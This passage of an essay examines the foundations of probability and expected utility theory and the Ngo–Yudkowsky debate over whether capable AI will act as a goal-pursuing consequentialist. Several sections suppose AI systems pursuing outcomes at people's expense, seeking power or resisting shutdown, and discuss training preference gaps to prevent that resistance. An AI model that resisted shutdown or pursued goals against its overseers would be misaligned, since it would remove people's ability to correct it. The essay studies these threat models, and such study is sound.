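In Halpern's example, with x = 3/5, y = 5/11 and z = 11/19, F(y, z) is 5/19 and F(x, y) is 3/11, as with multiplication. Associativity requires F(3/5, 5/19) to equal F(3/11, 11/19). With multiplication both are 3/19, but in the example one of them is (3 − δ)/19. Cox's conditions force associativity only for values that a person's beliefs take along some chain of nested events, and the example has only twelve outcomes, so there are finitely many such chains.

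We can repair the theorem by adding assumptions. The mathematician Jeff Paris assumed that the values of Bel come arbitrarily close to every combination of three numbers between 0 and 1, which requires infinitely many events. In a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern calls this neither natural nor reasonable, since many practical problems have finitely many outcomes. One could add an endless series of coin tosses to every problem, but that means having beliefs about events nobody was interested in. Halpern also corrects his earlier claim that Cox overlooked the gap. Cox had noticed it and assumed associativity, which Halpern considers a strong assumption too. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, point out that many correct proofs don't cover even a pair of fair dice, and they replace the technical conditions with an axiom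 about repeated events.

Cox's theorem holds with the added assumptions, but it is less impressive than its reputation. It was meant to show that probability follows from a little common sense, and common sense would not have suggested those assumptions. Critics also reject the more basic assumption that plausibility is a single number, which implies that for any two events, either one is more plausible or they are equally plausible.

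### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

For expected utility theory, the best-known derivation is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are options that give outcomes with known probabilities. There are four axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
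- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then the agent likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If B is between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that the agent likes exactly as much as B.
- **Independence.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, this doesn't change when we mix each of them with the same chance of some third option C.

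An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can assign a utility to each outcome so that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays as an example. Somebody likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility must be 0.75. This number summarizes the person's preferences. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone calculates the number, or that the person wants anything in particular.

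Every axiom has critics who reject it. Completeness requires us to be able to compare teaching two more people to read with helping two more people reach the age of sixty, an example used in the encyclopedia to question the axiom. Continuity conflicts with many people's claim that they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars, although the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

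The economist Maurice Allais challenged independence with choices like these, where somebody draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁, because it is certain, and L₃ to L₄, because they might get nothing either way. Write u for utility. Preferring L₂ to L₁ requires

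0.34 u($2,400) > 0.01 u($0) + 0.33 u($2,500),

and preferring L₃ to L₄ requires exactly the reverse, so no utilities fit both choices. We can conclude that these people are irrational or that independence is not a requirement of rationality. The theorem is compatible with either conclusion.

### A money pump

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't show that anything bad happens to people who violate its axioms. Coherence arguments, such as Dutch books and money pumps, are meant to show that an agent who breaks some rule of belief or choice exposes itself to a sure loss or ends up with an option worse than another it could have had. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* points out that Dutch books don't fill the gap left by the theorem, because they constrain a person's credences and not their preferences. Money pumps are meant to do for preferences what Dutch books do for credences.

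Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, they prefer the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges $20 for each exchange, so after three exchanges the academic has the original offer again and is $60 poorer. The dean can then repeat the exchanges.

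The obvious reply is that the academic should have seen this coming. If they know that all three offers are on the way, they can stop after the first exchange and keep the assistant professorship. Gustafsson accepts this and changes the order of the offers. The dean now announces that there will be up to three, and that accepting any of them ends the meeting:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
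2. If you refused that, exchange it for the associate professorship.
3. If you refused that too, exchange it for the assistant professorship.

The academic could keep the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers, but they reason backwards from the last one. At the third offer, they would take the assistant professorship, which they prefer to the full one. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and the assistant professorship, and they would take the associate one. The first offer is then a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship. They prefer the full professorship even at that price, so they pay $20 for something they already had.

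Gustafsson's argument assumes that at each step only the options still available matter. Some critics reject this premise. They think a rational person could resolve at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to that plan, even when the third offer looks attractive. Gustafsson argues at length that this resolute approach fails.

The classic money pump argument is also limited to cycles of strict preference, as Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Someone who is indifferent between one and two lumps of sugar in their coffee, and between two and three, but prefers three to one, violates transitivity without such a cycle. To cover these cases, Gustafsson had replaced the options with lotteries and added a principle about choosing between them. He also offers money pumps for completeness and independence, but for continuity he claims only an argument that is almost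 a money pump.

### Ellsberg's urn and a rival framework

The best-developed alternative to assigning every belief a single number is the theory of imprecise probabilities, which represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. These functions are like members of a committee, each with precise opinions. If every member puts the chance of rain between 0.2 and 0.5, that range is all we can say about the person's belief in rain.

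Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows why someone might want this. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one marble, and each bet pays $1 if it wins.

| Bet | Wins on | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
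| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, because they like to know the odds. If the probabilities of the three colours are r, b and y, someone who maximizes expected payoff prefers I to II only if r > b, and IV to III only if b + y > r + y, which means b > r. No single probability function allows both preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). But if the committee's estimates for blue cover everything from 0 to 2/3, a person who chooses the bet with the higher minimum expected payoff will choose I and IV.

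The rule about minimums is an addition to sets of probabilities. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* argues that these sets can make Ellsberg's choices permissible, but that without something further they don't explain why anyone would positively prefer those choices. Using sets of probabilities also requires us to drop completeness.

Supporters of precise probability reply that people may prefer known odds because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. They also point out that the precise framework can distinguish a well-tested belief from a guess. Suppose we start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Our probability of heads is 1/2 before any tosses, and it is 1/2 again after 50 heads in 100 tosses. A head on the next toss would raise it to 2/3 in the first case but only to about 0.505 in the second. But this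 difference gives us no reason to prefer betting on the well-tested coin.

Imprecise probability, the rival framework, also faces an awkward case. Suppose we know nothing about a coin's bias. One bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and another does the opposite. Together they win $5 for certain. But each bet's minimum expected value is negative, so somebody who looks only at that minimum would turn down the first bet and then the second. Adam Elga argues from cases like this that rational credences must be precise. Chandler replies that Elga hasn't established his principle about sequences of choices, and that at least one version of the imprecise theory satisfies a slightly weaker principle.

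Proof can't decide between precise and imprecise probability. Imprecise probability theory represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions. Each function obeys Kolmogorov's axioms, so if the axioms are consistent, the theory is too. It also has representation theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but without the completeness axiom, which says that a rational person must be able to compare any two bets. The two sides disagree about whether to accept this axiom, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can't settle the question because the axiom is one of its premises.

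### Calibration and success in use

Probability forecasts can be checked against what happens. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which they give a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability they use. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that American weather forecasters came close to this for rain. But weather forecasters get prompt feedback on thousands of similar cases, so we can infer little from their record about how well anyone can forecast wars.

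A good forecast needs more than calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one day from another. The score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 accounts for this. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, so a lower score is better. Saying "30%" every day scores 0.21. A forecaster who says "10%" on half the days and "50%" on the rest, and is calibrated on both, scores 0.17.

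Such records are evidence about a forecaster's probability models. They are less useful for testing the axioms themselves, because when people who obey the axioms compete with people who don't, arithmetic partly determines the result before anyone observes an outcome. For the person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.50 in either case. De Finetti proved that for any credences that break the axioms, there are others that obey them and get a better Brier score whatever the outcome.

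Some philosophers use de Finetti's result as a further argument for the axioms, based on accuracy instead of money. The argument's choice of score is contested. If we add up the errors without squaring them, both pairs of credences score 1, so neither has an advantage. Seamus Bradley denies that accuracy arguments, Dutch books or representation theorems prove that probability is the only adequate model of uncertainty.

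Experience can still favour one method over another when their forecasts differ. Lyon (2017) combined two models of vague credence, used them to derive a hypothesis about how to pool several people's estimates more accurately, and reported data that supported it. These data are a reason to pool estimates that way, but they support the underlying model less directly, because someone could use the same pooling rule without believing that credences are vague.

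A method can also succeed when its assumptions are false. Early spam filters often used Bayes' theorem as if words occurred independently of one another within spam and within legitimate email. Words don't occur that way, and the filters' probabilities were often far too close to 0 or 1. But the filters sorted mail well, because sorting depends only on which probability is larger. Their success was evidence for using them on email, not for the independence of words or the axioms of probability.

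Probability theory has been useful in gambling, insurance, genetics, physics and weather forecasting. This is strong evidence that many parts of the world fit its models well enough for the theorems to help. In Carnap's terms, the framework is fruitful. That is a good reason to try probability first on a new problem, though we then have to check the new model, as Pearson did with the dice.

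## The dispute over expected utility theory and its missing predictions

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable AI systems to choose actions by their predicted outcomes, roughly as expected utility theory describes, and to pursue those outcomes at people's expense. He calls this way of choosing "consequentialism". The long record of useful probability models doesn't show that future AI systems will choose actions this way. When he and Ngo discussed the forecast in writing on 14 September 2021, Ngo asked what expected utility theory had already predicted correctly.

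### Ngo's request and Yudkowsky's replies

In Ngo and Yudkowsky's transcript, Ngo first asks whether successful predictions in economics are important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky answers that the Apollo space program is much deeper evidence. Evolution shaped human brains for life on the savanna, and people later used those brains to reach the Moon. He thinks they could do this because the pattern that makes human behaviour coherent is simple, and a simple pattern can carry over to circumstances very different from the ones that produced it.

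Ngo replied that he was asking for successful predictions, not for evidence in general. He accepted for the sake of argument that the theory was deep, but said that deep theories tend to have applications nobody had thought of. If this one supports strong claims about minds we can't observe yet, he argued, we should also be able to use it to learn something new about minds we can observe. He added that people easily overestimate how much existing data favour an elegant theory, and he considered falsifiable predictions almost the only reliable protection against this.

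Ngo's point about overestimating the evidence seems stronger than his point about depth, because a very simple framework could be correct and still have few surprising consequences. But an outsider can't see how carefully Yudkowsky fitted his theory to what he already knew, and Hitchcock and Sober think advance predictions help most in such cases.

Yudkowsky explained the missing predictions by saying that people had already made the same ones for shallower reasons. He compared the theory with evolutionary psychology, which explains human motives by how they helped our ancestors reproduce. It implies that people enjoy sex. This impresses nobody, because everybody already knew it, but without evolution organisms would have no reason to enjoy reproducing more than rolling down hills. Expected utility theory similarly implies that people want some things more than others, and that they prefer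 actions likely to get them what they want. It also implies that if a regulation stops somebody from making money one way, they will look for another.

He was right that such retrodictions can be evidence. But how much they support a theory depends on what its rivals imply, and most rivals would also lead us to expect these facts. People who prefer L₂ to L₁ and L₃ to L₄ in Allais's lotteries also want some things more than others and look for ways around regulations, yet no utilities fit their choices. If expected utility theory gives Yudkowsky's observations a probability of 1, and a theory that allows Allais's choices gives them 0.95, the observations raise the odds of expected utility theory against that rival by only about 5%. They are strong evidence against the view that people's wants are random, but few critics of expected utility theory hold that view.

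Yudkowsky also said that the theory makes the same kind of claim about things we can verify and things we can't verify yet. Ngo answered that any theory can do that. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying it can happen only when a fallible person derives the predictions incorrectly. Ngo pointed out that whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions correctly was what they were disputing.

Yudkowsky next argued that we have observed only two general optimizers, natural selection and human beings. He said we can either reason from them as well as we can, or claim to be too humble to theorize and then rely on unstated theories. Ngo thought that having so few cases made it worse that nobody had used expected utility theory to predict anything about them.

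Ngo seems right here. Astronomers had only one solar system, but they could observe it thousands of times, and psychologists can likewise observe thousands of human choices. Having only two kinds of optimizer makes it hard to extrapolate to a third, but we can still test the theory on the two we have.

Yudkowsky did offer one advance prediction, that a large neural network trained until it solves many new kinds of problem will by default assign weights to outcomes and to possible paths through time. It will then roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. Nobody could check this in 2021, so it didn't meet Ngo's request for predictions that had already succeeded, but it is a forecast about real systems that could turn out to be false.

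### The central limit theorem as a prediction

Yudkowsky then asked whether numbers, addition and probability were deep fundamental theories. Ngo said they were, and that all three had led to very successful novel predictions. When Yudkowsky asked for one from probability, Ngo named most applications of the central limit theorem.

Yudkowsky replied that in that case he could claim for the theory every optimization algorithm that uses expected utility, such as optimal stopping. In the best-known stopping problem, an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. To maximize the chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should reject roughly the first 37% and then take the next one who is better than all of them. With many candidates, this succeeds about 37% of the time. Yudkowsky thought such claims were too easy to make and invalid,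 and had little to do with whether such calculations appear inside an AI. Ngo thought these examples were better than nothing but reflected shallower properties of the theory.

I think Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. The errors that Pearson studied counted against a belief about measurements, not against the central limit theorem. Likewise, if the employer's rule worked only 20% of the time, we would suspect that the candidates weren't coming in random order. But the examples show that people can calculate definite results from both frameworks, which is relevant to what Ngo later said he was looking for.

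Yudkowsky claimed less confidence than a physicist would. If the dispute were about thermodynamics, he said, he would just tell people that they were proposing a perpetual motion machine, and the debate would be over. He instead compared himself to somebody lost in a forest who makes a best guess at which way is north, and he agreed that it would be wrong to trust the guess as much as a detailed map. Ngo thought that the missing predictions were a large warning sign and that Yudkowsky was denying that such signs exist.

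They also discussed a forecast Yudkowsky made in 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would advance quickly. Yudkowsky had focused on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at improving itself. Capabilities then rose quickly for a different reason, when researchers trained neural networks with far more computing power. Yudkowsky considered his argument another correct one about the wrong subject. Ngo answered that anyone told in 2008 to expect a surprising revolution in AI should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to the subject. He thought the same applied to consequentialism now. This is a reason to be less sure of a forecast based on expected utility theory, though it doesn't count against the theory itself.

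### Asking Newton about calculus

After the transcript appeared online, Yudkowsky wrote the comment that distinguishes probability theory from Newtonian gravity. He suggested that people had brought Ngo up to expect any powerful theory to make bold advance predictions. Because those people also believed in probability theory, Yudkowsky suggested, Ngo had assumed that it must have made such a prediction and had searched until he found the central limit theorem.

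Yudkowsky contrasted someone who has a new empirical theory of gravity with someone who thinks arithmetic is a good tool for organizing what we know about a poorly observed phenomenon, and uses it to make empirical predictions. He thought we need different reasons to trust each proposal, but that explaining the difference properly would take a series of essays he had no time to write.

He illustrated it by imagining somebody questioning Newton. That person could sensibly ask how we know that the planets move as a particular piece of calculus describes. But it would be confused to ask Newton to prove first that calculus is powerful enough to deal with planets by showing some valuable object it had already produced, as one might have asked an alchemist. For the same reason, he wanted Ngo to ask how we know that the real thing ends up close to the abstraction.

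This is correct about calculus, but Newton could say exactly where his argument used it, as when he compared the Moon with a falling stone. To use expected utility theory the same way, we would have to say what an AI's options and outcomes are, and how to find out its preferences between them.

In reply, Ngo agreed that nobody needs to question the use of calculus in mechanics, because it is defined so clearly that there is little room for confusion. But before he could ask whether the world is close to Yudkowsky's abstraction, he had to know whether the abstraction made sense, and it was in Yudkowsky's head rather than his own. He felt much as he would if the financier George Soros told him that some event was a prediction of "reflexivity", Soros's theory that investors' beliefs about markets change those markets. Ngo thought the main problem with such theories was that, outside very special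 cases, they weren't defined well enough to make reliable predictions, rather than that they fit a particular case badly.

Ideally, Yudkowsky would have explained the whole abstraction. Because that was difficult, Ngo fell back on asking for impressive advance predictions, which he didn't think Soros could supply. He compared this to asking people to bet, which helps separate real predictions from explanations they make up afterwards. He denied that he was demanding predictions out of deference to scientific custom.

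Elsewhere in the comments he applied this to expected utility theory. He considered it well defined in "very limited artificial domains", but wasn't sure whether people who applied it to the rest of the world were still using a theory or only vague intuitions about how the formalism generalizes. He compared this, with deliberate exaggeration, to applying fluid dynamics to the economy. It is hard to say how fluid dynamics would be *wrong* about the economy, even though money flows and markets can be turbulent, because nobody has said what the theory would predict there. He did think there was something important about consequentialism, and he wanted Yudkowsky to describe it in a way that somebody offering only a metaphor couldn't.

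Ngo's doubt applies to the step from lotteries with known probabilities to a person or a neural network, and to Yudkowsky's broader idea of consequentialism. It doesn't apply to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which are exact. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who defended Yudkowsky's side in the comments, wrote that he didn't know of a good mathematical formulation of what Yudkowsky seemed to mean by "consequentialism", and that this made it harder to check whether two people meant the same thing. So Ngo had good reason to ask whether the concept was well defined.

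A commenter, dxu, thought the lack of advance predictions was a weak objection because Ngo hadn't said how he thought expected utility theory would fail. In dxu's view, critics should find a specific difference between AI and the cases where the theory works, and show that the difference undermines the conclusion. Ngo answered that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because by that standard we would also have to accept deep theories that link advanced AI to capitalism, symbolic logic and cultural evolution until someone refuted each of them.

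Another commenter replied that the bad theories have obvious counterexamples. The commenter argued, for example, that AI can't just be the next stage of capitalism, because an AI that killed everyone would end economic competition. Ngo pointed out that a believer could call this the final step in capitalism's growing destructiveness, or quote Marx on how capitalism contains the seeds of its own destruction. The commenter replied only that you know a real counterexample when you see it.

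That may be good enough for the person who sees it. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions, but said he was asking what other people should believe if they don't have time to acquire them. Those people need evidence they can check.

### Bacteria and Carnot engines

Wentworth did make an advance prediction, about how bacteria use chemicals. A bacterium can often turn substance A into substance B and B back into A, which is useful because its surroundings may contain too much of either. Doing both at once might only waste energy. Wentworth predicted that at any time we can assign a value to every substance in the cell, including the molecules that carry energy, such that the cell suppresses any reaction that uses up more value than it produces.

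Suppose making B from A uses one unit of an energy carrier, and turning B back into A uses none. Let the values of A, B and the energy carrier be a, b and e, with e greater than 0. The cell should run the first reaction only if b ≥ a + e, and the second only if a ≥ b. Both conditions would require a ≥ a + e, which is impossible, so the cell should suppress at least one reaction.

The same reasoning works for hundreds of reactions. A theorem about linear inequalities shows that positive values of this kind exist exactly when no combination of the active reactions uses up some substances without producing any others. The theorem would be true whatever bacteria did, but the application claim, that bacteria don't waste resources in this way, could be false. Wentworth hadn't seen any experimental results on this, so he offered it as an advance prediction. He acknowledged that the prediction is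 trivial for anyone who understands the theory deeply, since it amounts to saying only that organisms don't use their resources inefficiently.

This example doesn't involve probability, so Wentworth sketched another that does. An organism stores resources such as fat for an uncertain future. The value it puts on a store should be a weighted sum of what the store would be worth in each possible environment. Suppose lean times have a weight of 0.3 and good times 0.7, and that fat is worth 10 in lean times and 1 in good times. The organism should now value fat at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. The test is whether the same weights also explain how much the organism stores of everything else.

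Wentworth expected exceptions, mainly in the networks that cells use for signalling. Cells sometimes burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly to a change. Biochemists have found opposing reactions that run at the same time, called futile cycles, and some of these seem to produce heat or let a cell change direction quickly. Wentworth said that when the prediction fails, we should expect to find that the organism is doing something useful that we hadn't understood.

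Adam Shimi, who studies the methods of AI alignment research, objected that this seemed to protect the theory from any failure. Wentworth replied that he meant the second prediction to be falsifiable too. If biologists looked closely at an exception and found no hidden function, that would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

This is much like the procedure Smith describes for gravity. A biologist could check a suspected function independently by blocking a futile cycle and seeing whether the cell responds more slowly. But the procedure has the same weakness as in the case of Mercury, because a search that finds nothing can always continue. Wentworth's proposal would be a better test if he said in advance how long to search and what kinds of function count.

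Ngo called Wentworth's prediction a very useful example and wanted more like it. It is the best answer anyone gave to his request, but it supports less than Yudkowsky needs. Wentworth distinguished coherence, which his prediction is about, from consequentialism. A system can be coherent without choosing anything by its consequences, and a consequentialist with plenty of resources can waste many of them and still reach its goal. An efficient bacterium is therefore weak evidence about whether a capable AI will have goals that conflict with ours. Ngo thought Yudkowsky would see coherence and consequentialism as much more closely related than Wentworth did.

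A commenter called Vaniver compared expected utility theory to thermodynamics, which limits the efficiency of any engine that turns heat into work. If the engine takes in heat at an absolute temperature T₁ and releases it at a lower temperature T₂, the work it does can be at most

1 − T₂/T₁

of the heat it takes in. An ideal engine that reaches this limit is called a Carnot engine. With temperatures of 500 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 40%. If somebody showed Vaniver an engine that seemed to do better, he wouldn't give up thermodynamics. He would conclude that the engine had an unseen source of energy. He would change his mind if he saw enough such engines, or a different theory that explained them along with the old observations. Another commenter pointed out that the limit applies only to heat engines, so a more efficient electric motor wouldn't violate it.

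Suppose the engine takes in 1,000 joules of heat and does 450 joules of work, when the limit is 400. An investigator has to account for the extra 50 joules, and can check the fuel, the wiring and the thermometers. We have no comparable instrument for measuring utility. If a person turns down free money, we can say that they value something else more, but usually our only evidence of how much more is that same choice. Vaniver's confidence is reasonable for engines because physicists can measure the quantities in the formula separately. Defenders of expected utility theory need some equivalent before they can explain away exceptions with the same confidence.

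Thermodynamics also came up when dxu argued that some theories become impossible to doubt once we understand where they come from. By Noether's theorem, if the laws of physics can be stated in a certain standard form and don't change over time, energy is conserved. Somebody who understands this can no longer imagine a universe just like ours in which energy isn't conserved, but only because "just like ours" includes laws that don't change. Noether's theorem is certain, but physicists need observations to find out whether its conditions hold. The dispute about AI is over the corresponding conditions.

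Evolution has the same structure, so Ngo's description of it as a halfway case is useful. One commenter called natural selection a "Platonic inevitability" and thought that after matching the theory to a few systems, we needn't match it to each new one. Ngo's example of culture shows why we may have to. Ideas vary and spread, but people also change them deliberately and combine ideas from many sources, so results about genes may not carry over to culture.

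In an essay later in 2021, Shimi interpreted Yudkowsky's "deep knowledge" as mainly knowledge of what can't work. Thermodynamics, for example, lets a patent office reject a perpetual motion machine without studying the gears, though it doesn't tell an inventor how to build a good engine. This interpretation fits the transcript, where Yudkowsky says, while discussing consequentialism with Ngo, that his model forbids something Ngo's allows.

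On this reading, the lack of detailed predictions is less surprising, since the theory is meant to rule things out. But ruling something out is itself a prediction, and often a bold one. Patent offices can dismiss perpetual motion machines so readily because inventors tried for centuries to build them and failed. Nobody has a comparable record of failed attempts to build highly capable AI that isn't a dangerous consequentialist. Shimi also told Vaniver that even a powerful abstraction needs justification when someone applies it to a new domain.

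### The Bellman equation

One commenter suggested that the successes of reinforcement learning might count as predictions of expected utility theory. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Much of the field relies on the Bellman equation, which in a common form is

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)].

V(s) is the value of state s, R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The equation sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of what follows. A program can start with random values and adjust them until they satisfy the equation. Acting on those values is then optimal. DeepMind's programs used a version of this method to learn Atari games.

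These successes show that the framework is fruitful, in Carnap's sense. They aren't much evidence that other minds work this way, since engineers wrote the equation into the programs. Finding the same structure in a system that nobody designed to have it would be stronger evidence.

The equation also assumes more than expected utility theory does. For example, suppose someone must walk forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path, and can drop to a lower path but not climb back. They value a lifetime on the low path at 100 and a lifetime on the middle path at 0. If they value one step on the middle path followed by the low path forever at 90, then γ must be 0.9, and two steps on the middle path before dropping must be worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81. If they value that option at 85 instead, they don't violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but no constant γ with a fixed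 reward for each path fits their values.

In Atari games, the score determines the rewards. But if we observe an unknown system and can choose the rewards ourselves, the equation no longer rules anything out, because for any values we attribute to the system, we can choose rewards that make the two sides equal.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of a program that starts with a number and performs one of several operations on it in each round. Only the final number affects the program's score. If the score equals the final number, 97 has a value of 99 when one round is left, because the best available move is to add 2. If the program has stored 98 as the value, we can find the error by comparing that entry with the next round's values. We can't explain the error away with an extra reward for an earlier step, because earlier steps earn nothing.

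Even if we don't know how the program values the final numbers, we can detect an inconsistency in its choices. Suppose it can end on 98 or 99 from either of two starting points, and strictly prefers 98 from one and 99 from the other. No scoring of the final numbers explains both choices. So "this program maximizes expected utility" is testable here, but only because we assumed that its preferences depend on nothing except the final number.

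### Shah's argument that any behaviour qualifies

Rohin Shah had shown in 2018 that without such an assumption, any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function. A robot that does nothing but twitch, for example, maximizes its expected utility if its utility is 1 for any complete history of the world in which it always twitches as it actually does, and 0 for every other history. We can do the same for any other behaviour by giving a utility of 1 to the histories in which the system behaves that way and 0 to the rest.

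So if outcomes can be complete histories, "a capable AI will maximize some utility function" is true but predicts nothing. It doesn't imply that the AI will seek power or resist being switched off, since the twitching robot does neither. Shah didn't conclude that advanced AI will be harmless. People may well build AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful, but that argument doesn't rest on the claim about utility functions.

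In the transcript, Ngo asked a closely related question about what a utility function is defined over. Yudkowsky suggested learning the concept through exercises, such as finding ways to pump money out of agents whose choices seem to violate the theory. Ngo then asked about an agent that turns down money because of a concept like honour. Yudkowsky said that honour could be seen as helping to steer events towards a destination. Ngo observed that people often don't think of their moral rules that way, and Yudkowsky replied that this showed only how poorly people understand their own consequentialism. If an observer may always posit a hidden destination, we can't learn whether the agent is a consequentialist from its refusal of the money.

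Defenders of the theory can answer Shah by requiring the utility function to be simple. The function he gives the robot contains a complete description of its behaviour, so we can use it to predict a new action only if we already know what the robot will do. It resembles the five-number curve that passed through every measurement of the spring. In contrast, we can describe a chess program briefly by saying that it tries to win, and this lets us forecast its result against a weak player without knowing any of its moves. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple.

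This is a good answer, but it changes the forecast to one in which a capable AI has a simple utility function that mostly concerns outcomes in the world. No theorem about consistent choice implies this. An AI could consistently follow a strong preference about how it acts, such as a preference for not deceiving the people it works for.

Katja Grace, another AI researcher, replied to Shah in 2021 that coherence arguments still describe a pressure toward consistency. A system that pursues its goals inconsistently would do better by its own standards if it became more consistent. This seems plausible, and it makes coherence arguments somewhat relevant to systems that can change themselves. But the pressure only makes a system better at pursuing whatever it already values, including any preferences about its own conduct.

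### Thornley's objection and the replies

The argument from coherence to advanced AI usually has this form:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility, it is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another one available to it.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't choose such strategies.
3. So they will act as if they maximize expected utility.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales calls an argument of this kind surprisingly simple, given how hard it is to say anything confident about hypothetical AI systems. He concludes that the argument fails, but thinks we can learn something about how to model advanced AI from the way it fails.

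In the essay *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley disputes the first premise. Besides the gap in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, he points to agents that don't maximize expected utility, because their preferences are incomplete, but can still avoid choosing a strategy worse than another available to them.

Suppose an agent prefers option A to A−, which is A minus a dollar. It has no preference between A and B, or between A− and B. It isn't indifferent between A and B either, since an indifferent agent would prefer B to A−. If it starts with A, it might swap A for B and then B for A−, and end up a dollar poorer for nothing. Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it therefore refuses A− and keeps B, without having to decide how A and B compare.

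Shah's claim that everything maximizes some utility function is compatible with Thornley's claim that some sensible agents don't maximize any, because the two describe outcomes differently. If the outcomes are complete histories, we can invent utilities that fit any behaviour, including that of Thornley's agent. If the outcomes are just A, A− and B, no utilities represent that agent's preferences, since giving each option a number would make the agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. The first premise is therefore empty on the first description of outcomes and doubtful on the second.

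Yudkowsky responded to Thornley's essay by asking how such an agent avoids the complete class theorem. This result in statistics, due to Abraham Wald, says roughly that if no other rule does at least as well as a given decision rule in every case and better in some, then the given rule is equivalent to minimizing expected loss for some probabilities, or is a limit of such rules. But the theorem assumes a numerical loss for every outcome. An agent that can't compare A with B has no such numbers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

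Wentworth and David Lorell gave a more promising reply later in 2023. We can picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that makes a change only if every member agrees. Suppose there are two members, and that one of two opportunities will come up, each with a probability of 1/2:

| Opportunity | Gain to the first member | Gain to the second member |
|---|---|---|
| X | +3 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | +3 |

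If they wait to see which it is, the second member vetoes X or the first member vetoes Y, and both end up with 0. If they agree beforehand to accept either one, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. After the agreement they act like a single agent that adds up their gains, and that agent has complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences tend to become complete when an agent can commit itself in this way.

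The reply shows that the gaps can leave an agent worse off even if it avoids Thornley's money pump. But the argument works only if the opportunities are foreseeable, the members roughly agree about the probabilities, and the commitment holds once one of them stands to lose by it. If X were the only opportunity that ever came up, the second member would have no reason to agree. Whether an AI's training creates such conditions is an empirical question, and it matters because Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have gaps in their preferences so that they won't resist being shut down.

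*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* presents a theorem that starts from a different premise, that the agent is reflectively stable, meaning it would keep its way of making decisions even if it could change it. This premise is attractive for advanced AI because a system that can modify itself might keep doing so until it reaches a stable design. But the theorem covers only agents that are already consequentialists. Ngo doubted whether AI systems will be consequentialists in the relevant sense, and we would have to examine the systems themselves to settle that.

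## What these theories predict about present AI systems

Yudkowsky gave Ngo one advance prediction in 2021. He expected neural networks that can solve many new kinds of problem to "by default, usually, roughly" multiply the value of outcomes by their likelihood when dividing limited resources between plans.

Researchers have since tested parts of this prediction on language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and then usually get further training as assistants.

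### What would confirm the 2021 prediction

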